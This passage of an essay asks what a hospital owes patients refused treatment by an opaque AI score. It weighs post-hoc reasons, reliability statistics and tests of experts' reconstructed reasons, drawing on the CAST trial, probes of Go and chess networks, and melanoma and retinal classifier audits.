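The complaint so far has been that the patient receives false information. Some public lawyers add that she is entitled to have someone reason about her case, and that a correct report about a machine would not satisfy this claim. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that officials respect people as agents partly by giving them adequate reasons, and that an agency fails to show this respect when it relies on a prediction that nobody can understand or independently verify. They consider this a real drawback in every such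 case, but one that better predictions can outweigh.

They are concerned only with outputs that people cannot check when they receive them. Facial recognition does not raise the problem, even when its workings are opaque, because an official can compare the two faces, whereas nobody can check the patient's 0.31 in this way.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi also worry that as such decisions become common, opaque algorithms might partly reverse what the sociologist Max Weber called "disenchantment", the process in modern history by which people came to see the world as something they could understand rather than as a place of mysterious powers. Government by officials who decide on expertise and reason was part of that process. With opaque algorithms, people might find more and more of public life incomprehensible, even if the decisions are more accurate. Reconstructed reasons would make this change harder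 to notice, because patients would still receive letters about kidneys and hearts even as fewer refusals depended on what the letters described.

Officials can also lose track of the reasons for a decision. Cofone (2026), in *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning*, argues that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI. His example is the Dutch tax authority, which for most of the 2010s used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. The system gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. The civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims received no information about why the system had flagged them, and the authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

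A reviewer in that position is under some pressure to find a reason. If he notices a missing receipt, he may treat it as the reason for suspicion. The family will then argue about the receipt, and their dual nationality may never come up. This is more troubling than the specialist's letter, because an official who finds his own reason for suspicion may also become more confident that the flag was right.

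*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025), an essay for an Australian public law blog, considers a different arrangement, in which the AI supplies the reasons as well as the recommendation. Nevada planned to have generative AI read the transcripts and evidence in unemployment-benefit appeals and draft rulings for a human referee to review and sign. The state expected this to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Frank Pasquale fears that busy referees would simply approve the drafts.

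Pasquale draws on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed bridge and land that First Nations women held sacred. The law required a minister to consider people's representations, but he had relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to what people had written. Pasquale concludes that in many cases a person has to do the thinking, however good the machine's draft is. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as ticketing a driver filmed running a red light.

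In Nevada a machine would write the reasons and a person would sign them, whereas in the hospital a specialist writes the reasons after a machine has produced the result. The specialist may think hard about the patient's kidneys, but his thinking could not have changed the outcome, and Pasquale's argument is about thought that could. If he studied the patient's record before seeing the score, she would at least get a hearing, but she still would not learn why she scored 0.31.

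### An appeal against the wrong reason

Suppose the patient appeals. According to the refusal letter, her kidneys work at 35 per cent of normal. She pays for a new test, which shows 90 per cent, and the laboratory admits that it mixed up her sample with someone else's. The hospital enters the corrected value and runs the system again. The score is still 0.31 because the kidney result never affected it, so the refusal stands.

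The specialist can go back to the record and find another reason, perhaps her lungs. If she disproves that too, he can look for a third. Each letter might be reasonable by itself, but by then she has good grounds to suspect that her answers don't matter, because she is arguing with the specialist and the score doesn't depend on what he believes.

The false reason can also hide a mistake. Suppose a loose electrode distorted her heart tracing, and this lowered her score. With a clean tracing she would have scored 0.52 and received the treatment. She never asks for a new tracing, because the letter gave her kidneys as the reason, and the hospital has no reason to repeat it either. She would have been better off with a letter that gave no reason and invited her to have all her test results checked.

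This is the strongest point in favour of the view, because it doesn't depend on anyone having a special moral claim to the truth. Even a hospital that cared only about treating the right patients would want her to look for errors in the data that affected her score. The specialist's letter leads her and anyone helping her to look elsewhere.

### If the hospital binds itself to its letter

One reply is that the hospital could promise to reverse the refusal if the reason it gives turns out to be false. The patient would then get her treatment once the kidney test was corrected. "Poor kidney function" would still not explain the score, but the refusal would now depend on that reason. She could contest the decision by contesting the reason, and the specialist would have to take more care over what he wrote.

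Keeping the promise can take treatment away from patients who are more likely to benefit. Suppose the score is a patient's chance of benefiting, and is accurate on average even among people who win appeals. The treatment is scarce, so when the hospital reverses a refusal, it must turn someone else away. If 100 patients who scored 0.31 replace 100 who scored 0.45, about 31 people will benefit instead of 45. The hospital bought the system because it predicts better than its specialists, yet it now sets the prediction aside whenever a specialist's reason fails. The displaced patients will never know that they lost the treatment because of an appeal.

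The promise also treats similar patients differently, because who gets the treatment depends on what the specialist chose to write. Another patient could have the same score and the same laboratory error, but a letter that mentions her age. Because her age is correct, the refusal would stand.

Specialists would also soon learn to write letters that are harder to challenge. A reason such as "your general condition" is almost impossible to disprove. A letter with six reasons is nearly as hard to challenge if the hospital has to reverse its decision only when all six fail. The hospital could ban vague letters and require one specific reason, but then it would lose more appeals and set aside more of the system's predictions.

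The hospital has already reopened the case. It corrected the kidney result, ran the system again and got 0.31. A milder promise, to reopen the case without guaranteeing a reversal, would therefore leave the decision unchanged unless someone is willing to overrule the score.

If the hospital wants kidney function to decide who gets treatment, it can say so in advance and apply the rule to everyone. Babic and Cohen recommend something close to this. They would make interpretable models the default and require evidence that an opaque model is more suitable before anyone uses one. For scarce organs, they think it may be right to accept a less accurate model so that patients can see which features counted. Patients could then check the relevant results and plan around the rule, and the loss in accuracy would not fall only on patients displaced by someone else's successful appeal.

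The loss from using a simple formula might also be small. Babic and Cohen cite a model with three simple rules that predicted reoffending in Broward County, Florida, as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system. The hospital's system outperforms its specialists, but a good formula might too, so the hospital would have to test one to find out whether the system is better. If no formula comes close, the hospital can use a weaker one and accept that fewer patients will benefit, or it can keep the system and admit to the people it refuses that it does not know why they scored as they did.

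## The view that reliability is owed and reasons are not

A hospital that cannot explain its AI system's scores may still be able to show that they are accurate, and on this view it owes the people it refuses nothing more. It should test the system on patients like them, tell them how often the system is wrong, and stop sending letters in which doctors supply reasons after the fact, such as poor kidney function.

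### Treatments that worked before anyone knew how

The philosopher Alex John London defended this view in 2019 by pointing to how medicine already works. An engineer can explain why a bridge will hold because engineers understand nearly everything that affects it. Doctors seldom have that kind of knowledge. As with paracetamol, they prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for decades without being certain how it works.

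Theories about how a treatment ought to work have a poor record by comparison. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed they were mistaken. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though each began with a theory of why it should help. Companies drop some of these drugs for commercial reasons.

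London also thinks that doctors' own judgments are often opaque. A doctor deciding whether a trial's results apply to an older patient with diabetes relies on associations she may be unable to state, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. London concludes that putting explanation ahead of accuracy is "unwarranted in domains where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking". Buijsman (2026) quotes this passage in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* and then argues against it.

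### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, shows how badly a plausible reason can mislead. After a heart attack, the heart's lower chambers sometimes produce extra, early beats, and survivors who have them are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats. Pratt and Moye explain in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the investigators wanted to test whether suppressing them would reduce deaths from abnormal heart rhythms.

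The investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six early beats an hour but mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, while a portable monitor recorded the heartbeat. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, and a drug had suppressed the early beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients went on to the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo. The investigators therefore already knew that the drugs suppressed early beats in the people who would be taking them.

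After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 per cent), against 22 of the 725 on matching placebos (3.0 per cent). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives one-year survival as 90 per cent with the drugs and 95 per cent without them. Moricizine had not contributed to the excess deaths, and the investigators went on testing it in a second trial, CAST-II.

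Before the trial, a doctor could have correctly told a patient that he had extra heartbeats, that people with extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and that this drug would stop the extra beats. The drug would still have made him more likely to die. The investigators discovered this by counting deaths, and when they published the final results they still did not know how the drugs had caused the additional deaths.

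But CAST also shows that an accurate predictor can be a poor guide to treatment. Early beats did predict sudden death, so a system that used them to predict who would die might have had a good record. Doctors wrongly assumed that suppressing the beats would help. The hospital therefore has to test both whether its scores match what happens to patients and whether patients do better when it allocates treatment by score. London accepts this, and asks for trials that compare a system with usual care and measure outcomes that matter to patients.

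### Whether there is a right to an explanation

London's argument is about medicine, where causal knowledge is thin. Karlan and Kugelberg argue more generally, about decisions by opaque algorithms in any field. Their argument has four premises:

1. People mean different things by a "right to an explanation". The most plausible versions are a right to have one bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on "public reason" (roughly, the idea that those in power must justify its use in terms that citizens who disagree with each other can all accept), and a right to a general explanation of a whole system of automated decisions.
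2. Each of these is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it.
3. Those who defend such a right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for others in similar areas of scientific and social policy, and have no good ground for doing so.
4. Sometimes only an explanation will do, for instance when nothing else would expose an unjustified decision about one person. But these cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right.

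They conclude that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, there is no such right.

The refused patient's case illustrates the second premise. If she wants to know whether the hospital treats her district unfairly, she needs a comparison of refusals across districts more than an explanation of her own score. If she wants to know what would have changed her score, the answer may be impossible to get. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that a useful explanation has to identify difference makers, factors without which the decision would have gone the other way, in a form that serves the person's purpose. Taylor thinks such explanations are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from many automated systems, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes.

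The third premise is more doubtful. A government may use a complicated statistical model to set a limit on air pollution, and few people think each resident has a right to have the model explained. But the limit is the same for everyone, whereas the hospital has refused one patient something it gave to others. That difference seems relevant to what the hospital owes her.

The fourth premise is a claim about frequency, and it is hard to check. If only an explanation would expose a certain kind of mistake, a hospital without explanations will not count those mistakes.

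### What a checkable explanation costs

Explanations can also make decisions worse. In the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, Cordasco and Véliz objected to a right based on self-advocacy, and their objection supports this view too. They argued that when deciders have to discover what matters as they go, explanations that people can check come at the expense of accuracy. Suppose that 100 doses produce 42 extra recoveries when the hospital follows a published rule, and 50 when it follows the system. The additional eight come from distinctions that nobody has written down, so patients have no standard against which to check an explanation of them. The hospital would have to give up those eight recoveries to offer explanations that patients can verify. Cordasco and Véliz find the same conflict in human decision-making, and they think that organizations sometimes owe people a full explanation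 anyway, for the sake of legality, fairness or trust.

Using a simple rule may sacrifice fewer than eight recoveries, as the three-rule model of reoffending suggests. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear tendency for accuracy to fall as measured explainability rises, though they cannot show that a simple rule would match this system.

### What the hospital would write instead

On this view, "poor kidney function" adds nothing to the letter. Suppose 31% of patients who score 0.31 benefit, whether or not their kidneys are healthy. Then someone who knows the patient's score learns nothing more about her prospects from hearing about her kidneys. If patients with poor kidneys benefit more or less often than their scores imply, the system is wrong about them, and the hospital should report that error.

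The record of errors that would replace the specialist's reason is hard to compile. The hospital cannot get it by following up the people it refused, because they never had the treatment. Researchers can still use a trial to check many scores together, even though nobody can check a single score of 0.31 on its own.

Suppose that before the hospital introduced its cut-off, it found 1,000 patients who scored between 0.26 and 0.36 and drew lots to decide which 500 to treat. Of the treated patients 255 recovered, and of the others 100 did. That is 51 in 100 against 20 in 100, so the treatment made the difference for about 31 in 100. The letter could then say:

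> We have too few doses for everyone, so we gave them to the patients our computer system predicted would benefit most. It estimated that you had a 31 in 100 chance of recovering because of the treatment, and we treated people with a chance of 40 in 100 or more. We do not know which of your results led to this estimate. We have tested the system on 1,000 patients with estimates close to yours, and 51 in 100 recovered with the treatment, compared with 20 in 100 without it. So about 31 of every 100 people we refuse with an estimate like yours would have recovered only with the treatment. We enclose the results we entered for you. If you think any of them is wrong, we will repeat the test and run the system again.

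This letter is more candid than the specialist's about what she may lose by the refusal. It also doesn't steer her away from checking for a loose electrode that might have distorted her heart tracing, since the tracing is among the results she can question. But if the hospital encloses forty results, she will have little idea which to question first.

### One patient and the average

The patient could object that she asked about her own case and the hospital answered with its record on a thousand other patients. Grant and colleagues hold that deciders owe each person duties of consideration, which are partly about what deciders know and partly about how they act. A hospital with an excellent record might still not have considered her case.

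Supporters of reliability can reply that the specialist's reason is also based on other patients. "Patients with kidneys like yours gain less" reports an average from a trial, and a doctor who relies on experience is remembering other patients. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reasons, unlike statistics, are about individuals, but it doesn't settle which patients the hospital should compare her with.

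In the hypothetical trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the benefit runs from about 25 to 37 in 100, entirely below the cut-off of 40. Suppose that only 60 of the 1,000 patients had kidneys as bad as hers, and that 15 of the 30 who received the treatment recovered, against 6 of the 30 who did not. The estimated benefit is almost the same, 30 in 100, but the interval now runs from about 7 to 53, so it does not show that she belongs below the cut-off. The hospital can give her a fairly precise estimate for a broad group, or a much less precise one for people who closely resemble her.

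Buijsman objects that general information about a system helps people protest against its use but does little to help them challenge a single decision. Someone may accept every fact in her file and still think that the decider combined those facts badly. To argue that, she has to know how they were combined. Nothing in the letter would tell her, and supporters of reliability can only reply that such cases are rare.

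### Groups that the average hides

A system can be right about 90 per cent of patients and still be almost useless for some of them. If it is right about 52 per cent of patients in a group that makes up 5 per cent of the total, and about 92 per cent of the rest, its overall accuracy is still 90 per cent. A patient in the small group who reads that figure will get a false idea of how reliable the system is for her.

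In 2020, according to Buijsman, the philosopher Krishnan answered a similar worry about discrimination. Krishnan argued that people can detect a bias by comparing outcomes between groups, and that engineers have ways to reduce it without explaining the model. The hospital could therefore publish its error rates separately for men and women, for each district, and for patients with poor kidney function.

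This works for the groups somebody thinks to check. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, more than there are patients in the trial, so the hospital has to choose which groups to check. If the specialist suspects that the system misjudges kidney patients, he can ask for their results separately, which would be a better use of his knowledge than the refusal letter.

### Whether the record holds in use

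A system that beat every specialist in testing may do worse on the ward. It may have relied on a shortcut, such as the make of scanner, that does not carry over to another hospital. Or the hospital may use its predictions for a purpose they weren't meant for. In a well-known case, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than average. The prediction was correct, because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that kept them out of intensive care because of it would have put them in danger.

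London thinks the pneumonia case shows the importance of knowing which question one can answer with the data, though critics often present it as an argument for interpretable models. The network could predict who would die under existing care, but nobody had tested it as a guide to who needed less care. He would limit each system to the tasks for which it has been validated and keep checking its performance as conditions change.

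Buijsman's main reply to London is that an accurate system may still not lead to accurate decisions, because people have to act on its output. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose AI was right 85 per cent of the time did worse than those whose AI was right 75 per cent of the time, apparently because they made less effort. Publishing a system's accuracy may not help much either. In a study by Yin and colleagues, people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and still agreed 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate. Most of the explanations that researchers have tested did little to help, which Buijsman attributes to their failure to make the systems understandable. He concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, there is no objection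 to it on grounds of outcomes.

The hospital could avoid the problem by letting nobody overrule its cut-off, but then nobody would catch a swapped blood sample. The system would also come close to acting autonomously, which critics find hardest to accept. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations.

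To keep checking, the hospital must also treat some people whom it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it gives five of every 100 doses to patients who score about 0.31, chosen by lot, instead of to patients who score about 0.41. After 2,000 doses, it has lost about ten recoveries and has results for 100 treated patients with low scores, which is enough to reveal a large error but not a small one. If it never treats such patients, it will still be citing the original trial in its letters long after the patients and the treatment have changed.

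## The view that a reconstructed reason is a hypothesis to be tested

On the last of the four views, a reason that an expert reconstructs is a conjecture about the system, so the hospital should test it if it can and, until then, tell the patient that it is only a conjecture. Suppose the specialist had told the engineers who run the system, instead of the patient, "I suspect that her kidneys lowered the score." That would have been useful because the engineers could check it.

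Wang describes how to test the explanations that language models give for people's choices. Whoever offers an explanation must say exactly what it is about, support it with the right kind of evidence, and claim nothing beyond the cases in that evidence. The evidence must also rule out weaker rival explanations, such as that the narrator learned the outcome first and then wrote a reason to fit it. A human expert who explains an AI's judgment after the fact is presumed to be doing the same until someone shows otherwise.

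Such conjectures are more promising in science, where researchers can test them. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that researchers can learn from systems that outperform them by combining tools for explaining AI with causal reasoning. A wrong conjecture also does less harm in a laboratory, where it wastes an experiment, than in a refusal letter, where it may lead a patient to lose her appeal.

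### How little plausibility adds

Suppose that in 1,000 letters a specialist names a feature of the patient's record as the reason for the system's low score, and that he is right in 300 of them. A colleague who judges whether the reasons are plausible accepts 95 per cent of the correct ones, but also 85 per cent of the wrong ones, because specialists only name features that could explain a low score. He therefore accepts 285 correct reasons and 595 wrong ones, so his approval raises the probability that a reason is correct from 30 per cent to about 32 per cent.

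An engineer now takes the same 1,000 letters, removes the named feature from each patient's record (for example, by replacing a poor kidney result with a healthy one) and runs the system again. Suppose the refusal becomes an approval in 80 per cent of the cases where the specialist was right and 10 per cent of those where he was wrong. The decision then changes in 310 cases, and the specialist was right in 240 of them, a probability of 0.77. When the decision does not change, the probability that he was right falls to 0.09.

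The engineer's test can miss a correct reason if other values that go with kidney disease are enough to keep the score low. It can also appear to confirm a wrong reason, because the training data may never have combined a healthy kidney result with a kidney patient's other blood values, and the system's output may then be erratic.

A check is useful to the extent that correct reasons pass it more often than wrong ones. A correct reason is 8 times as likely as a wrong one to pass the engineer's test, but only about 1.1 times as likely to win the colleague's approval. It would take 19 colleagues judging independently to match one run of the system, but doctors who learned from the same textbooks do not judge independently.

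These figures are invented, but a hospital could measure its own. Wang suggests withholding or swapping outcomes to see whether the explanations change with them. The hospital could give specialists some records with the wrong scores. If they explained the false scores as readily as the real ones, their explanations would be almost no evidence about the system. A more discerning specialist, who accepted only 30 per cent of wrong reasons, would be worth asking, because their acceptance of a reason would raise its probability from 0.30 to 0.58.

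The hospital has already run the engineer's test once by accident. When it corrected the patient's kidney result after her appeal, the score stayed at 0.31.

### Reading a concept inside the system

Researchers can also look for the expert's concept inside the system by training a probe, a simple classifier that detects a named concept from a network's internal activity. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used probes to look for concepts from Go players' vocabulary in two Go-playing networks.

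Tomlin and colleagues collected 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers commented move by move on the games of weaker players. The 9,524 games on full-size boards came with 458,182 comments. For each position, the researchers noted which of 30 common Go terms the comment contained. They then fed the position into two networks, one that had learned by imitating human games and ELF OpenGo, which had learned by reinforcement, much like AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero. They trained probes on the activity of every layer in each network to predict which terms the comment would contain.

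They scored the probes by AUC, which is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen position whose comment contains the term than to one whose comment does not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.50.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Reinforcement network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | An attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | A repeating sequence of captures | 0.80 | 0.86 |
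| Wall | A row of stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | A threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Cut | A move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | To require an immediate response | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Some of the low scores are due more to the comments than to the networks. Volunteers mentioned things that never happened in the game, left out what was obvious to both players, and used words like "force" in their everyday sense. When Tomlin and colleagues instead used simple rules to detect walls, cuts, eyes and ladders on the board, the average AUC rose to 0.96 for one network and 0.98 for the other.

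McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that AlphaZero's network represents many human chess concepts, although it learned only from games against itself. This is encouraging for experts who reconstruct reasons, such as the Go professional Fan Hui, who wrote commentaries on AlphaGo's games, because the system may represent the concepts they use.

But a network may hold a concept without using it. The hospital's system receives the kidney results as input, so a probe could probably find them in its early layers even if later layers didn't use them. Tomlin and colleagues also tested ordinary words as controls, and their probes predicted "opponents" with an AUC of 0.85 in one network and 0.89 in the other, well above the scores for "atari". They think this is because the word tends to appear alongside certain Go concepts. They don't claim that either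 network uses the information their probes detect.

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) cites a clearer case from Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Lovering and colleagues found that a Hex program's internal activity encoded which places on the board no longer mattered, but the program still played there.

One remedy is to change the network's internal activity and see how its behavior changes. In a 2023 preprint on AlphaZero, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues pushed the network's activity in the direction that represented a chess theme, such as making use of a vacant square. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on that theme, and the effect was larger for themes the researchers had located more accurately. This is much better evidence than a high AUC that the network uses a concept.

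### A model that uses the experts' own words

Probes may still be needed even though some Go programs now write their own commentary. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how well one of these programs handles two basic terms. They further trained LoGos, a language model that recommends and explains moves, on Go terms, win rates and the comments that Tomlin and colleagues had collected.

A move is atari if it leaves an opposing group with only one empty neighbouring point, so the next move can capture it. A move is sente if the opponent has to answer it nearby, which lets the player keep the initiative. Atari is often but not always sente, since the opponent may prefer to lose two stones for a larger gain elsewhere.

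Chen and colleagues built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone. In the first position of each pair, a move A is atari, meaning it threatens to capture a group on the next turn. In the second, that group has an extra empty point next to it, so A threatens nothing. KataGo, a strong Go program, gave A an average win rate of 48 per cent in the first positions and under 5 per cent in the second, while an alternative move B stayed near 50 per cent in both. Chen and colleagues chose the pairs to have this pattern.

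The language model labelled A correctly in both positions in only 14.6 per cent of the pairs. In 58.1 per cent it called A atari both times. It also tended to favour the moves that it called atari. In the second positions, where the atari label was always false, it clearly preferred one of the two moves in only about a tenth of cases. Among those cases, it chose A 91 per cent of the time when it had called A atari and half the time when it had not.

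The label therefore helps predict which move this model will favour, even where nothing on the board justifies the word. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the label causes the preference, since both could come from something else, such as a cluster of stones that merely looks vulnerable. They tested only one small model, and stronger ones may do better. Still, their pairs are a good pattern for testing an expert's reason, because they change what the reason refers to and little else.

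### Teaching the system's judgment to grandmasters

An expert who understands why a system judges as it does should be able to predict its judgments in new cases. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with chess concepts they extracted from AlphaZero and taught to four of the world's best players.

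They had to find the concepts without knowing what to look for. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so for any position there is a line of play that it prefers and there are others that it rejects. At each step of a line, the network's activity is a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights, v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, for which the weighted sum is at least as high on the preferred line as on the rejected ones at every step t:

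v · z(preferred, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t)

A list that meets this condition corresponds to something that increases when AlphaZero's preferred moves are played. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since those were likely to be difficult.

Many of the resulting concepts were familiar to chess players or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and checked whether it improved on new examples. They discarded 97.6 per cent at this stage. They then discarded 27.1 per cent of the remainder because these fit the patterns in grandmasters' games at least as well as those in AlphaZero's own games.

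The preprint names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Three players had 12 puzzles in each round and went from 0 to 5 correct, from 4 to 7, and from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 afterward.

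Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. The study had no comparison group that skipped the lesson, and the players may have learned only to expect strange moves. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

The players' comments are reconstructed reasons. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move of developing the bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, inviting Black to chase it away by moving a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. After seeing this, the grandmaster wrote that the move "is clever as it provokes h6", and that the pawn on h6 would give White a target for a pawn advance. Schut and colleagues instead point to a continuation AlphaZero considered, which includes a queen sacrifice that works only if Black's pawn is on h6. Both are good reasons for the move, but the study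 did not test whether AlphaZero's preference depended on either.

Before the lesson, another grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move but missed a queen move that was part of the plan, saying "it didn't occur to me". After the lesson, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move on a related puzzle. An expert can therefore agree with a system's answer while understanding only part of the idea behind it.

The grandmasters learned from examples, and nobody tested the sentences they wrote. To test the specialist's sentence in a similar way, the hospital could ask two groups of doctors to predict new patients' scores, after telling only one group that poor kidney function lowers the score. If the informed group predicted better, the sentence would be a useful guide to the system, but it could still be wrong about the cause. Suppose that patients with poor kidney function usually have abnormal heart tracings,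 and the system uses only the tracings. The sentence would still help doctors predict scores, but correcting a patient's kidney result would not change the score.

### Men's eyes and women's eyes

Ophthalmologists cannot tell from a photograph whether a retina is a man's or a woman's, but neural networks can. *Learning from small data* cites an early system that did so with an AUC of 0.97. The experts had no reasons to offer for the networks' judgments, so researchers had to look for some.

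One of these studies, *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on 84,743 photographs. On photographs from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data, the network was right for 85.4 per cent of healthy eyes, but only 69.4 per cent of those with disease in the fovea, the part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. This suggests that the network uses the fovea. Heat maps from other networks have highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but a heat map shows only which areas of a photograph influenced the network's answer, not which features in those areas did.

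In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained their own network and used pictures of what it responded to only as inspiration for 14 specific hypotheses about how men's and women's eyes differ. They tested all 14 on 100 photographs that were new to the network, and nine showed a significant difference. They tested those nine on 400 more photographs, and five held up. Men had longer blood vessels, more branches, more junctions, greater vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.

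The second round was necessary because some false hypotheses pass by luck. If someone tests 14 false, independent hypotheses at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance that at least one will pass is about 51 per cent.

Delavari and colleagues next taught the new features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than non-experts, but they improved greatly after a brief session. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes both the hope that such tools will reveal unknown biological relationships and the warning that they will lead to false conclusions. The retinal study supports both, since it produced five discoveries and nine failed hypotheses.

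All of this evidence is about eyes, and even if men's retinal vessels are longer, the network may rely on something else. Yamashita and colleagues measured about 40 features that clinicians already knew how to describe. Using the ones that differed between men and women, they could classify only 77.9 per cent of eyes correctly. The best networks do much better, so they are probably using something that nobody has yet named.

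### Changing the picture

To learn which features of an image a classifier uses, researchers have to change the image and see how the classifier's output changes. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did this in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* with five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two were smartphone apps for the public.

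For each classifier, the researchers trained generative models to make two altered versions of a photograph. Both looked realistic and close to the original, but the classifier rated one benign and the other malignant. Two dermatologists, working separately and without knowing how the classifier had rated each image, examined thousands of pairs. They picked the image that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. Unlike the hospital's specialist, the dermatologists were looking at changes that had altered the classifier's output.

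In most pairs they noticed darker pigmentation in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But they also noticed differences that should not matter, such as hair or a pinker tint on the surrounding skin. One classifier, ModelDerm, generally rated darker lesions as less dangerous in magnified images, which its training had not included. If a dermatologist had attributed one of its "malignant" verdicts on those images to dark pigment, they would have been citing a feature that generally made the verdict less likely.

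DeGrave and colleagues then tested one of these findings by changing the tint of 20,260 images. Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's predictions toward benign and Scanoma's toward malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. They could not test most of the other features this way, because no reliable method existed for changing only a pigment pattern, for example. They also acknowledge that the dermatologists may have missed patterns that mean nothing to a human. This is likely to be a bigger problem with a superhuman system than with these five, which all performed poorly on a set of images that none had trained on.

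Unrealistic images are sometimes better for this purpose. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that images need not be clinically plausible if the aim is to find the smallest change that would alter a classifier's prediction. An expert who rejects medically absurd images might therefore reject those that expose a shortcut of the kind some chest X-ray systems have used. But a classifier may respond to an absurd image in a way that it never would to a real patient's image.

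The tests used to check a reconstructed reason also need to be tested. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (November 2026), Rahman, Islam and colleagues trained classifiers to detect one known feature each and checked whether an audit could identify it. Their audit used an image generator with a separate control for each of seven features on a melanoma checklist. At first, the audit failed on a classifier meant to detect a blue-white veil over the lesion. Veils are so rare that the "high veil" and "low veil" training images differed more in their blood vessels than in their veils, so the classifier had probably learned to detect vessels. After Rahman and colleagues matched the training images on the other features, the audit identified the right feature for all 16 new classifiers. TCAV, a common method that looks for concepts in a network's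 internal activity, identified it for 11.

The controls were still imperfect. Turning up pigmentation increased the veil more than it increased pigmentation itself. Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, which carried no information about melanoma. The rule that had approved the 16 matched classifiers would have accepted four of these 18 as pigmentation detectors. If the hospital engineer's false-alarm rate were also 22 per cent, instead of 10, a changed decision would raise the probability that the specialist was right to only 0.61. Comparing the size of the effects was more informative, because the real melanoma classifiers responded to pigmentation about four times as strongly as those trained on shuffled labels.

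### Three things the hospital could honestly write

Wang's rule is to give an explanation credit for the strongest claim that the evidence supports, and no more. A refusal letter that followed it could contain three kinds of statement:

> Our system estimated that you had a 31 in 100 chance of recovering because of the treatment. In a trial of 1,000 patients with similar estimates, about 31 in 100 recovered because of the treatment. Before seeing this estimate, one of our specialists read your record and expected you to gain little from the treatment because your kidneys work poorly. He suspects that your kidney results also lowered the system's estimate. We have not tested this, and it may be wrong.

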